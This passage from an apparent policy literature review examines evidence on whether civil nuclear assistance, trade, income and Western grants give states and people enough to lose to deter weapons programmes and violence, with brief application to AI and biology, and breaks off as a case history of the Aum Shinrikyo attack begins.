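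Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's technical cooperation projects since 1972. These projects are the most widely available source of nuclear assistance and part of what countries receive for giving up weapons. Projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle had a substantial and statistically significant association with later decisions to seek a bomb. The fuel cycle runs from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel, so it includes enrichment and reprocessing. A project on cancer treatment or crop breeding would give a weapons programme much less. The result suggests that some of the assistance countries received for giving up weapons made them more likely to seek them. But a government already considering a bomb would also have been more likely to request fuel-cycle projects than medical ones.

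### Power reactors without bombs

Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) instead examined whether countries with nuclear power stations are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Miller used data from 1954 to 2000, with one entry per country per year. To reduce the chance of mistaking an effect for a cause, he compared each country's reactors in one year with whether it started a weapons programme the next year. The programme counts below are calculated from his percentages.

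| Country's situation | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

The estimated link between nuclear energy programmes and the pursuit of nuclear weapons depends on whether unfinished reactors are counted. When they are, countries with energy programmes appear more than twice as likely as other countries to seek a bomb. That difference comes from only two or three extra cases, because these countries started four weapons programmes in 780 country-years, and the 0.20% rate of other countries would have produced one or two. One of the four was Iran's, which began during the war with Iraq, when construction at the Bushehr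 nuclear power station had stopped.

Richer and more industrialised countries are better able to build both reactors and bombs. When Miller allowed for this, the odds that a country with an energy programme would seek weapons in a given year were 1.4 times those of a similar country without one. That would raise a yearly chance of 0.20% to about 0.28%. A strong industrial base multiplied the odds by more than seven. In seven of nine versions of the analysis, the estimated effect of energy programmes was a slight reduction in risk, and none of the nine estimates was statistically significant at the usual level.

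The order of events in some countries also counts against the theory that reactors lead to bombs. France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan began building power reactors after starting their weapons programmes. Argentina was the only country with a working power reactor before it sought weapons, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb. Another 28 countries had nuclear energy programmes and never pursued weapons, including some that faced security threats, such as Finland and both Germanys.

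Once a country had started a weapons programme, having a nuclear energy programme made little clear difference to whether it succeeded. Since 1954, four of the nine weapons-seeking countries with energy programmes have acquired the bomb, compared with three of the eight without. The second group includes North Korea, where an international consortium briefly worked on power reactors in the early 2000s. If North Korea is counted in the first group, the gap widens to 50% against 29%. Countries with energy programmes had no consistent advantage when Miller used two other scholars' lists of weapons programmes.

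This is good evidence that power stations do not routinely lead to bombs, but weaker evidence that they have no effect. If energy programmes doubled the yearly risk from 0.20% to 0.40%, they would have led to only one or two additional weapons programmes in 47 years, which a statistical test could easily miss. Miller acknowledges this problem but replies that the conventional view predicted a large effect and that most of his estimates were small and negative.

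### Why the findings conflict

Fuhrmann counted agreements, while Miller counted reactors. More than 20 countries signed agreements about nuclear power but did not begin building a power reactor before 2004. Fuhrmann classified them as recipients of assistance, but Miller classified them as having no energy programme. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) are on Miller's list of countries that pursued nuclear weapons. There have been so few weapons programmes that classifying these five countries differently could account for much of the disagreement between the two studies.

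Both findings may therefore be correct. Miller suggests that a power programme attracts more scrutiny than a research project and gives a government more to lose. The two groups of countries may also have wanted different things. A government that mainly wants electricity finishes its reactors, while one that mainly wants the option of building weapons may be content with training and a research laboratory. In that case, completing a reactor would be a sign of peaceful intentions rather than a cause of them.

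Other scholars have challenged Fuhrmann more directly. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) debated his article with him in the journal that published it. Philipp Bleek ran his own statistical models of when countries sought and acquired weapons, and found support for neither Fuhrmann nor Kroenig. In some of the models, countries that received civil assistance were significantly less likely to acquire a bomb. According to Hymans, Bleek did not believe that assistance could have this effect and suspected that the models omitted an important variable. His suspicion is reasonable, but an omitted variable could just as easily produce Fuhrmann's positive association. Alexander Montgomery obtained a result similar to Bleek's and was more willing to believe it.

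### What the comparisons cannot separate

A government that wants nuclear weapons has good reasons to ask for civil nuclear assistance. Suppose that 10 out of 100 countries secretly want nuclear weapons, and that half of those 10 and none of the others eventually start a weapons programme, whether or not they receive assistance. Eight of the 10 obtain assistance, as do 20 of the other 90. Four of the 28 assisted countries will then start a programme, or 14%, compared with one of the 72 unassisted countries, or 1.4%. The rate is ten times higher among assisted countries even though assistance had no effect.

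A government may start a civil nuclear programme partly because it already wants weapons. Sweden, for example, planned its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to lay the foundation for weapons. Comparing reactors in one year with weapons decisions in the next doesn't rule this out, because a government may privately want a bomb for many years before formally deciding to pursue one.

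Suppliers also choose whom to help. Fuhrmann's dissertation reported that countries already pursuing weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology, and countries that had legally renounced weapons were less likely to. A companion article, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009), found very little sign that suppliers selected recipients for their commitment to non-proliferation. Suppliers mostly favoured allies and countries that shared an enemy with them.

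These preferences could bias the results either way. A country that shares a dangerous enemy with its supplier has a reason to want a bomb, which makes assistance look riskier than it is. An ally under American nuclear protection has less need of its own weapons, which makes assistance look safer. Miller's models control for rivalries, recent military disputes and nuclear-armed allies, but they can't control for how frightened a government was, because no dataset records it.

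Seventeen weapons programmes since 1954 are too few for elaborate statistics. Researchers have nevertheless reported more than thirty causes of nuclear proliferation as significant, far more than can be reliably distinguished with so few cases. Some of these results probably arose by chance.

The bargain may also have changed the behaviour of countries that received no assistance. If most governments renounced weapons because they trusted the treaty to make their neighbours do the same, recipients and non-recipients both became safer, and comparing them would miss this benefit. Suppose that without the bargain every country would have a 0.5% chance of starting a weapons programme each year, and that with it the chance is 0.3% for recipients and 0.2% for other countries. A study would correctly find that recipients are 50% more likely to start a programme, but abolishing the bargain would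 raise every country's chance to 0.5%.

Claims about a world without Atoms for Peace remain largely speculative. Henry Sokolski, a prominent critic, thinks that nuclear weapons would have spread anyway, but much later and to fewer countries. His view is plausible for countries such as India that relied on foreign help, but harder to assess for those that gave up weapons plans partly because they needed foreign fuel.

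### Whether assistance makes a bomb easier to build

Hymans accepts that assistance advanced some weapons programmes but argues that it held others back. He objects to what he calls the "give-get" model, in which a country automatically acquires whatever capability a supplier sends it. Research on technology transfer in other industries has found that recipients often lack the practical knowledge that comes only from hands-on experience. Montgomery applied this finding to nuclear assistance.

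Hymans argues that civil assistance can increase a country's nuclear knowledge while making it harder to keep and control the scientists who have it. A secret weapons programme needs skilled people to spend years on work that other countries condemn. He draws on the economist Albert Hirschman, who observed that dissatisfied members of an organisation can leave ("exit"), complain ("voice") or stay loyal. Foreign training and contacts help scientists find jobs abroad and give them more confidence to challenge their government at home.

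Hymans tested this on Yugoslavia under Josip Broz Tito. The country received generous nuclear help from the United States, the Soviet Union and several European states when controls on its use were minimal, so if assistance reliably produced weapons capability, it should have done so there. Using interviews and archives, Hymans found that the scientists' international ties made them less likely to stay loyal and more likely to object or leave. Their departures and disputes undermined the programme's original ambitions and hastened its collapse.

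This is persuasive evidence that the effect can occur, but one country cannot show how common it is. It is also hard to say how far Yugoslavia would have got without foreign help, and its programme may have gone further with assistance even though it collapsed. The argument fits closed dictatorships less well, because scientists can leave only if their government lets them travel. The case also barely affects the statistics, because the list Miller used records Yugoslavia as having explored nuclear weapons but never pursued them.

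There is less doubt about enrichment and reprocessing. Miller cites a count of 21 countries that built such facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, 15 of which had nuclear energy programmes. Countries like these could build a bomb relatively quickly if they decided to. Miller replies that a country with only the potential to build weapons cannot start a nuclear war. That is true while the country chooses not to build them, but a new government could reverse that choice much faster than inspectors could remove the capability.

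### Whether assistance changes what governments want

In several countries, the nuclear establishment pushed its government away from weapons because it depended on foreign trade, whereas Fuhrmann expects such establishments to push for them. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, Japanese nuclear industry officials opposed even discussing a Japanese bomb because they feared for their plans to reprocess used fuel. Japan had other reasons for restraint, including American protection and strong public opposition to nuclear weapons, so the industry's influence is hard to isolate.

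The connection is better documented in Taiwan. Officials met in 1977 to discuss American pressure over the country's nuclear activities. Most said Taiwan had to accept the American demands, because nuclear power would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled its fuel supply.

The same dependence developed gradually in Sweden. The country had hoped to produce bomb material as a by-product of its energy programme, but by the early 1960s using its planned reactors for that purpose would have violated the spirit of its agreement with the United States. Swedish officials then concluded that reactors running on enriched uranium would be cheaper. The United States deliberately kept the price of this fuel low to encourage countries to choose such reactors. It would supply Sweden's fuel and insist on inspections, so the energy programme ended up making a bomb harder to build.

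These cases are the best evidence in the nuclear record for the stake argument. The benefits were large, governments depended on them, and the supplier could take them away. But the cases are weak evidence that the benefits made any government more peaceful in its aims. The Taiwanese officials weighed what they would lose, and might have decided differently if they had been able to make their own fuel. All three countries were allies or friends of the United States, which Miller admits made them easy cases for his theory.

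### Whether inspection and the threat of sanctions deter

Nuclear energy programmes are hard to hide because they need foreign equipment, large buildings and specialists whom intelligence agencies can watch, and they usually come with IAEA inspections. Miller tested whether this visibility helped intelligence agencies, using 60 declassified US intelligence assessments of countries pursuing nuclear weapons. The middle row of the table is what remains after subtracting his two reported rates.

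| Assessment of the weapons programme | Country had an energy programme | Country had none |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated its progress | 15% | 52% |
| About right | 37% | 33% |
| Overestimated its progress | 48% | 15% |

American analysts were much less likely to underestimate a weapons programme if the country was also building or running power reactors. But they were hardly more accurate, because nearly half of their assessments were too alarming. These false alarms matter because Bohr argued for openness partly on the grounds that it would stop governments from exaggerating one another's progress. Visible reactors seem to have drawn attention without providing enough information to determine their purpose.

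The comparison has other weaknesses. Governments that most wanted to hide a weapons programme may have avoided building power reactors, so secrecy could explain both the lack of reactors and the poor intelligence. The 60 assessments cover only 15 countries, and the government chose which assessments to declassify. The gap was no longer statistically significant when Miller counted only reactors already operating.

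Countries pursuing weapons alongside an energy programme faced US sanctions in 29% of the years they did so, compared with 9% for the others. This suggests that getting caught had consequences, but it doesn't show that they stopped anyone, because a country under sanctions had already started a weapons programme. In earlier research, Miller found that unilateral US sanctions had rarely forced governments to end existing weapons programmes. He thinks the threat of sanctions works better on governments that have not yet started one.

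South Korea and Taiwan are partial exceptions, since both started weapons programmes and gave them up in the late 1970s. The United States threatened to cut off their nuclear supplies, and Canada told South Korea that it would get no more reactors if it built a reprocessing plant. Both governments also risked losing American military protection.

Four countries with nuclear energy programmes acquired the bomb anyway. France did so before the United States had adopted a strong non-proliferation policy, and faced no sanctions. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan but waived them when it had other priorities. South Africa's leaders believed that sanctions would continue because of apartheid even if they gave up the bomb. None of the four governments had good reason to believe both that it would lose its nuclear supplies if it built weapons and that it would keep them if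 it stopped. Inspections can help deter weapons programmes only if someone is willing to act on the findings.

That willingness may matter less as the United States loses ground as a nuclear supplier. In 2017 American companies had export orders for only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide, and Russia had become the dominant exporter. A 2020 report on proliferation trends by the Washington think tank CNAS concluded that the United States was losing its ability to use nuclear sales to prevent the spread of weapons, and that sanctions were likely to become less effective as countries found ways to reduce their impact.

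Buyers can already resist stricter terms. The United Arab Emirates accepted a legal ban on enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with Washington, which the Arms Control Association quotes. Saudi Arabia has refused similar terms. A former head of the State Department bureau that negotiates these agreements wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that his staff had repeatedly tried to get the Saudis to promise not to make their own bomb material. Press reports of the recent US-Saudi deal mentioned no such promise. Miller advises against insisting on it, because a buyer can turn to Russia, and the United States would then lose all influence over the programme. His advice is sensible if Washington would use that influence later, but the Indian and Pakistani cases suggest that it might not.

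### Technologies that people can copy and hide

The restraint that Miller describes depends on a continuing supply of fuel and parts. When he wrote, only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, while 31 had nuclear power stations. A supplier could therefore threaten to stop deliveries years after building a reactor. A downloaded AI model or a published genetic sequence needs no further supplies, so whoever released it can't make a similar threat. Controlled access is closer to the nuclear case because the provider can still withdraw it.

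Activity is also much harder to see outside the nuclear industry. Satellites can detect a reactor but not the copying of a file, and a laboratory working on a dangerous virus can look like any other laboratory. The closest parallel within nuclear technology is the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it. R. Scott Kemp, whose work Miller draws on, found that countries with fairly modest skills could build centrifuges, and that most of those that developed them independently did so undetected. In 1983 the CIA judged that Iraq would probably need a foreign reactor to get a bomb by the 1990s. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology in secret and was probably within a few years of a basic weapon when the Gulf War interrupted its programme. If the nuclear bargain worked poorly for centrifuges, it is unlikely to work better for software.

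The policy of sharing a technology's products but not the means to make them is easier to apply in other fields. The results of Kroenig and of Brown and Kaplow both support it, although neither study can rule out that states seeking weapons chose the more dangerous kind of help.

Hymans's argument could also apply to biology and AI, wherever a government needs talented people who have opportunities abroad. It would be weaker if AI systems could do the scientists' work, because the government would then have the skill without relying on people who might resign.

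All of these studies concern governments, which have power stations to lose and territory that inspectors can visit, so their findings cannot be applied to terrorist groups or lone attackers, who have neither. The studies also do not measure all the consequences when a recipient passes technology on, as the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan did through his smuggling network.

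## Prosperity, trade, trust and the will to do harm: surveys, statistics and experiments

A nuclear supplier can threaten to withhold fuel, but countries and people mostly stand to lose more ordinary things by doing harm, such as trade, income or a career. Researchers have studied whether having more of these to lose is associated with fewer wars, less terrorism and less willingness to work for hostile governments. Catastrophic misuse is too rare to study this way, so all the evidence comes from smaller and more common kinds of harm.

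### Countries that trade with each other

The belief that trade brings peace goes back at least to Montesquieu in the eighteenth century, and it was a main reason for European economic integration after the Second World War. The historical record is mixed. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, note that trade grew in the late nineteenth century while military conflicts were frequent, and that trade and conflict both collapsed between the world wars.

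To get a clearer answer, political scientists have compared pairs of countries. John Oneal and Bruce Russett, among others, found that pairs that trade more with each other fight less. Katherine Barbieri found the opposite. Martin and colleagues note that Barbieri did not control for distance, which could explain her result, since neighbours tend to trade more than distant countries do and also to fight more, because they have borders to quarrel over.

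A made-up example shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose neighbours have a 4% yearly chance of a military dispute if they trade heavily and 6% if they do not, while the chances for distant countries are 0.2% and 0.3%. Heavy trade goes with a third less risk in both groups. But if 80% of the heavy traders are neighbours, and only 10% of the light traders are, the overall risk is 3.2% for heavy traders and 0.9% for light traders. A researcher who ignored distance would conclude that trade makes disputes nearly four times as likely.

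War also reduces trade, so a link between trade and peace could run in either direction. According to Martin and colleagues, neither side of the earlier debate had tested a model in which trade and war affect each other. Their model starts with a dispute between two governments. Each government knows its own prospects in a war better than the other does, and has a reason to exaggerate them to win concessions. Talks can therefore fail even when a settlement would leave the two countries better off overall.

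The model predicts that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, because they would lose more by fighting and so are more likely to settle. It also predicts that openness to the rest of the world makes war between them more likely, because each country can replace what it used to buy from the other and so would lose less by fighting.

Martin and colleagues first used data from 1950 to 2000 to estimate how much trade countries lose when they fight. In their preferred estimate, a military conflict cut trade between the opponents by more than 35% from its normal level, and full recovery took about 17 years. The opponents' exports to other countries did not change detectably, and their imports from other countries fell by about 5%, so an aggressor keeps nearly all its trade with countries other than its victim.

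They then estimated that the growth of two-way trade and openness to the world over the last 30 years of the period had a net effect of raising the probability of conflict between nearby countries by around 20%. Countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart had about a 5% chance of a military dispute in a given year, counting displays of force as well as wars, so a 20% increase would bring it to 6%. The effect on distant countries was very small.

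The evidence that two-way trade prevents conflict is weaker than the evidence that openness to the world promotes it. When Martin and colleagues compared each pair of countries only with itself at other times, the link between two-way trade and peace disappeared, while the link between openness and conflict remained. This is a demanding comparison because it removes lasting features of a relationship, such as a friendly history, that might explain both heavy trade and peace. They had warned that errors in the trade figures of warring countries would hide some of the protective effect. They also report that a method using only outside influences on trade supported both predictions, that two-way trade reduces conflict and that openness increases it.

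The model predicts that globalisation makes local wars more likely but a war among many countries less likely. A world war would presumably cut countries off from their alternative suppliers too, so they would have far more to lose than in a local war. The prediction about larger wars is the most encouraging part of the theory for catastrophic risk, but these statistics do not test it.

The model also assumes that leaders care about the welfare of a typical citizen. A dictator who would keep the gains of a war while others suffered the harm has less reason to avoid war than the trade figures suggest.

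These results make the stake argument more specific. A country's total prosperity matters less than what it would lose by attacking a particular victim. A benefit-sharing scheme with many interchangeable suppliers could make a country richer while giving it little reason to spare any one of them, unless the suppliers had agreed that all of them would cut it off if it attacked one.

### How war destroys the trust that trade needs

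Trade can discourage war only if people are willing to trade with the other side. *War Signals* (Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti, 2013) models this problem for two ethnic groups in one country.

1. One group decides whether to attack the other. An attack destroys trade between the groups for that period.
2. Members of the two groups meet in pairs to do business. Dealing honestly pays only if the partner does the same.
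3. Each group judges the other's honesty from the history of war and peace, and passes that judgement on to its children.

A war makes the victims think the other group contains few honest partners. Fewer of them cooperate afterwards, so trade shrinks, and both groups have less to lose in the next dispute. The damage is the same even if the war started by accident or a belligerent minority started it, because the victims see only the attack. One unlucky war can therefore leave a society in what Rohner and colleagues call a war trap, with repeated fighting and little trade even in the peaceful years.

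In this model, peacekeepers have no lasting effect unless trade between the two sides resumes. Forced separation can make matters worse by preventing people from learning that the other group is more honest than they thought. Measures that make trade between the groups more profitable, such as teaching each group the other's language, reduce conflict.

Civil wars recur as the model predicts. Rohner and colleagues used data on 174 countries from 1949 to 2008, divided into five-year periods. A country that had a civil conflict in one period was 36 percentage points more likely to have one in the next than a country that had not. The gap was still 30 points after they allowed for income, democracy, oil, geography and ethnic divisions.

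The evidence about trust is much thinner. It comes from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries whether most people can be trusted. Where the share who said yes was about 14 percentage points higher, the chance of civil conflict in the following period was five points lower. This estimate is based on only 101 observations, and too few countries were surveyed repeatedly to compare a country with itself over time. Rohner and colleagues do not claim that trust caused the difference. The question is also about people in general, and someone who trusts their neighbours may still distrust another ethnic group.

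There is better evidence that fighting destroys trust. In a companion study, Rohner and colleagues examined violence in Uganda between 2002 and 2005, which followed a change in American policy towards insurgents after the attacks of September 2001. Because the change came from abroad, low trust in particular districts is unlikely to have caused the fighting. Trust then fell more in districts with heavier fighting and among the ethnic groups directly involved.

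Bohr hoped that openness would reduce enmity between the great powers. The Ugandan evidence suggests that a violent incident can quickly undo such progress, which is a reason to prevent accidents and to explain them when they happen. We cannot infer from this evidence whether two nuclear-armed governments would come to trust each other by trading or by inspecting each other's laboratories.

### The income and education of terrorists

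After the September 2001 attacks, many politicians and academics called for aid and schooling to reduce terrorism. *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (Krueger and Malečková, 2003) found very little evidence that this would work.

Their most detailed data came from biographies of 129 dead fighters that the Lebanese movement Hezbollah published in its newspaper. They compared the fighters with about 120,000 Lebanese people of similar age. The schooling and age figures below combine some of the study's categories.

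| | Hezbollah fighters | Lebanese aged 15 to 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Living in poverty | 28% | 33% |
| Illiterate | 0% | 6% |
| Attended secondary school or higher | 47% | 38% |
| Aged 18 to 25 | 83% | 37% |

The fighters were slightly less likely to be poor, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the biographies showed whether a fighter was poor in only 50 cases. The evidence that the fighters were better educated was stronger. Most had died in attacks on military posts or other guerrilla activity, and only three in suicide bombings, so the sample represents an armed resistance movement better than it represents people who set out to kill civilians.

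Claude Berrebi, whose study Krueger and Malečková summarise, found a similar pattern in 285 biographies of Palestinian attackers from the magazines of Palestinian organisations. Suicide bombers were less likely than other Palestinians of similar age to come from poor families, and much more likely to have finished secondary school and gone on to college.

These comparisons reflect both who volunteers and whom the organisation accepts. Suppose 1,000 poor people and 200 better-educated ones volunteer for a group that needs only 50 members. If the group prefers educated recruits, its members will be educated even though most of the volunteers were poor. Krueger and Malečková take this possibility seriously. A Hamas leader told Nasra Hassan, a United Nations relief worker, that his organisation's biggest problem was the crowd of young men asking to go on suicide missions.

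The selection rules also matter to the stake argument. According to Hassan, the organisations generally turned away people who were their family's only earner, or who were married with family responsibilities. The organisations may have doubted the commitment of people with so much to lose, or may have wanted to spare the families. Either way, they selected people with less to lose at home, whatever their income.

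Opinion polls avoid the problem of selection because they don't depend on whom armed groups choose to recruit. A Palestinian research centre surveyed 1,357 adults in the West Bank and Gaza in December 2001, during one of the worst periods of the conflict. Supporters of armed attacks on Israeli targets outnumbered opponents by 68 percentage points among people educated beyond secondary school, compared with 46 points among illiterate people. Support was lower among the unemployed (74%) than among students (90%). But approving of attacks in a poll is very different from carrying one out, and these views were specific to that conflict.

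Payments to bombers' families did not appear to matter much either. Organisations usually paid a family between $3,000 and $5,000, and Saddam Hussein was widely said to have raised the payment to $25,000 in March 2002. In later work, Krueger found no drop in suicide attacks shortly after Hussein's government fell.

Krueger and Malečková conclude that terrorism is mainly a response to political conditions and long-standing feelings of indignity. They admit that their data are too patchy to rule out an effect of poverty. But the findings count against the simplest version of the stake argument, in which people with comfortable lives do not attack because they have more to lose. The education result is also worrying for the risk of catastrophic misuse, since educated people are better able to use a difficult technology.

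### Poor countries, rich countries and the ones between

A well-off person might still become a terrorist because others are poor. Krueger and Malečková tested this by tracing international terrorist events between 1997 and 2002 to the attackers' countries of origin. The poorest countries seemed to produce more attackers than the richest, but the difference could have been chance. It disappeared when the researchers allowed for civil liberties, which are usually weaker in poor countries.

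International attacks are a small part of terrorism. *Poverty, Political Freedom, and the Roots of Terrorism* (Abadie, 2004) cites a database that recorded 1,536 domestic and 240 international events in 2003. To cover both kinds, Abadie used terrorist risk ratings for 186 countries that a commercial agency had prepared for investors.

In Abadie's initial comparison, a country with twice the income of another had a risk score about 11% lower. The difference shrank as Abadie allowed for political rights, linguistic divisions and geography, until it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Terrorism also damages economies, which makes poverty look more dangerous than it is. Abadie tried to correct for this by using only the differences in income predicted by a country's distance from the sea, and again found no significant effect. Distance from the sea predicted income only weakly, though, so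 this check could have missed a moderate effect. The risk scores are also analysts' judgements rather than counts of attacks.

Political freedom had a clearer relationship with terrorism. Risk was highest in countries with an intermediate level of political rights, and lower in both free countries and the most repressive ones. North Korea had the lowest risk score. Abadie suggests that harsh repression may suppress terrorism, while countries moving towards democracy often have weak governments. Closed societies can still be dangerous, since a state with no terrorists can run a secret weapons programme.

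Later work found that income may also have a curved relationship with terrorism. Enders (2014) reports that attacks were concentrated in middle-income countries but shifted towards poorer ones after the early 1990s, as religious fundamentalist and nationalist groups became more influential. Fitting a straight line to the data can hide a curve like this. If poor, middle-income and rich countries had one, three and one attacks respectively, the line would be flat, and a researcher might conclude that income made no difference.

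The data mostly compare different countries, so they do not establish how terrorism changes as a single country grows richer. If the same curve did apply within a country, making a very poor country moderately prosperous could increase terrorism before further growth reduced it. The shift since the 1990s suggests that the relationship depends on which movements are active, so it is a poor basis for predicting what the next kind of attacker will be like.

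### Weapons scientists with something to lose

Most terrorists could not make a weapon of mass destruction. The scientists of the former Soviet Union were a more relevant group, because many had the necessary skills and had suddenly lost their livelihoods. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994.

Some former Soviet weapons scientists were desperate. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* recounts that Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the Obolensk biological weapons laboratory, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 because he needed work. Western governments feared that others would approach Iran or North Korea. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States responded in part by creating civilian jobs for weapons experts. The International Science and Technology Center in Moscow also gave them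 research grants. Because the scientists already had the dangerous knowledge, these programmes could give them more to lose without adding much to their ability to do harm.

Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes to test whether Western grants made scientists less willing to work in rogue states. Half of those surveyed had received such grants. About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The figure was 12% among those who had received a Western grant and 25% among those who had not, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball.

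The gap is too large to be due to sampling error, although the published figures are slightly inconsistent. With half the sample in each group, rates of 12% and 25% would average 18.5%, but the overall rate reported in the lecture was 21%.

The grants may not have caused the difference, because scientists who win Western grants are probably more successful and have more contacts abroad, and may already have been friendlier towards the West. The fairest comparison would be with the 12% of the sample who had applied for a Western grant and been refused, since they had also wanted one. That group contained only about 70 people, and the 25% figure combines them with the scientists who had never applied.

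The conference paper *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* also reports that Russian grants were not associated with less willingness to work for hostile states, which makes the effect of Western grants more believable. If successful scientists were simply more content, those with Russian grants should have been less willing too. Western grants may have worked because they paid more, or because they connected scientists to foreign colleagues whose respect they wanted to keep. But Western funders may also have chosen different people, and a survey at one point in time cannot show which explanation is right.

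The survey's methods could also have exaggerated the benefit. The grant programme that Ball and Gerber were evaluating paid for the survey. If the scientists knew this, those with grants had an obvious reason to give a reassuring answer. The Ministry of Atomic Energy refused access to its institutes, so the sample left out many of the people most able to help build a nuclear bomb. Scientists who had done weapons-related research were no more or less willing than the others, which slightly reduces that concern.

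Respondents who said they would consider a job might also not take it. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, reported that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. The survey asked about working in their own field, not about building weapons, so some respondents may have had civilian research in mind. The survey could also understate the risk, because someone seriously planning to sell secrets is unlikely to tell an interviewer.

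Even if the grants halved willingness, the effect on the danger would depend on how many scientists a hostile government needs. Among a hypothetical 10,000 scientists with relevant skills, a fall in the willing share from 25% to 12% would cut a recruiter's candidates from 2,500 to 1,200. That would make it harder to recruit a large team with many specialities, but would make little difference to a government that needs two people. In discussing the Moscow centre, the National Academies warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, could do the damage.

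Scientists could also help a foreign weapons programme without leaving their jobs. Parrish and Robinson (2000) found that concern had shifted from emigration to foreign students learning about weapons and missiles at institutions in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. A grant that keeps a scientist in Russia does not prevent such teaching unless it comes with conditions on teaching.

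Critics also thought the money helped the wrong institutions. Lincoln Daily News (2011) quotes one who argued that supporting weapons institutes had probably undone whatever good the programme did. A defender credited the Moscow centre with building a civilian research community almost from nothing in a country where 85% of scientists had worked in military laboratories. The survey gives the defenders some support, since 61% of respondents said Western grants and contracts had encouraged more non-military work. Both claims could be true, because a grant can redirect one scientist's research while helping to keep the institute open.

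Scientists' willingness to refuse dangerous work did not depend on money alone. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a later analysis of the same survey, found that most scientists felt responsible for how others used their research, but that younger ones were more individualistic. Younger scientists were also more likely to consider working for a hostile state, perhaps because of their values, or just because people without families and senior posts can move abroad more easily.

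Repeating the survey could have shown what happened when Western support ended. In April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Commission suspended research cooperation with Russian organisations and cut off their funding, according to Index on Censorship. But CISRus' *From the Personal to the Global* (2025) explains that researchers can no longer travel to Russia for interviews and that survey data from the country are now hard to trust. The best direct test of the stake argument therefore remains a single survey from the early 2000s.

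### Paying to destroy other people's money

Researchers struggle to separate causes from coincidences in surveys and statistics, because people are not randomly assigned to be rich, educated or trusted. Economists can control such conditions in a laboratory, but the acts they study there are much less serious. In "money-burning" experiments, volunteers can destroy other people's earnings and gain nothing from it.

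Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald published one of the first such experiments in 2001, as *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* Volunteers won money by betting, and some also received arbitrary gifts that made them much richer than others. Each person could then pay to destroy a larger amount of someone else's money. Nearly two-thirds did so, and they destroyed about half of all the money the volunteers had earned. When the price rose, people destroyed less, but the reduction was usually proportionally smaller than the price increase.

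Inequality affected whom people targeted. Volunteers who had done badly mostly burned the money of those whose gains looked undeserved. The richest burned rich and poor alike, perhaps because they expected others to burn their money anyway. This suggests that people who receive shared benefits may resent a gap they consider unfair, even if they are better off than before. The volunteers who burned money also had something to lose and chose to give up part of it, which complicates the stake argument.

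In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2009), Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh report an experiment in which two people received equal amounts of money and each decided how much of the other's to destroy. In one version, each could see what the other had done. In another, the computer sometimes destroyed money at random, so victims could not tell whether their partner was responsible. People destroyed money in fewer than 10% of decisions in the first version and almost 40% in the second.

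Fear of retaliation could explain that difference, so Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann ran a version in which people played only once and the victim could not respond (*The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, 2011). About 11% paid to destroy money when the victim would know that a person had done it, compared with about 26% when the loss might have been due to chance. Concealment still had an effect, although a smaller one. Some people evidently dislike being seen as nasty even by a stranger who cannot punish them.

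Because Abbink and his co-authors set the conditions themselves, these experiments are better evidence of cause than any of the studies of terrorists or scientists. People did more harm when nobody could trace it to them, which supports the part of the stake argument that depends on detection. But most people who could hide their actions still left the other person's money alone, so concealment changes only some people's behaviour.

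Scarcity is harder to test in a laboratory, because an experimenter cannot make people grow up poor. Sebastian Prediger, Björn Vollan and Herrmann ran the game with livestock herders in southern Namibia for *Resource Scarcity and Antisocial Behavior* (2014). The herders shared an ethnic background, but some lived where the grazing land was much poorer, and they were nearly twice as likely to pay to reduce another person's income. The result suggests that lasting scarcity makes people more spiteful, but the two areas may have differed in other ways, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments on concealment. It also seems at odds with the finding that terrorists are no poorer than their neighbours, though scarcity may increase petty harm between people who compete for the same land without leading any of them to political violence.

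The sums in all these games were small, and the victims soon recovered. The rules also allowed players to destroy other people's money, and some probably did so because the experiment seemed to invite it. The share of players who burned money ranged from about a tenth to nearly two-thirds, whereas very few people would ever attempt mass murder. A policy could halve the number of people willing to burn a stranger's money without affecting anyone who would attempt mass murder.

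## Case histories of attacks, secret programmes and mutual inspection

Too few people and governments have sought the means of mass murder to study them through surveys or experiments, but investigators have reconstructed in detail what some of them did. These histories show how they got access, what they stood to lose and what stopped them. In other cases, governments opened secret nuclear sites to foreigners, much as Bohr had hoped.

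### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo carried out a chemical attack on the Tokyo underground. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

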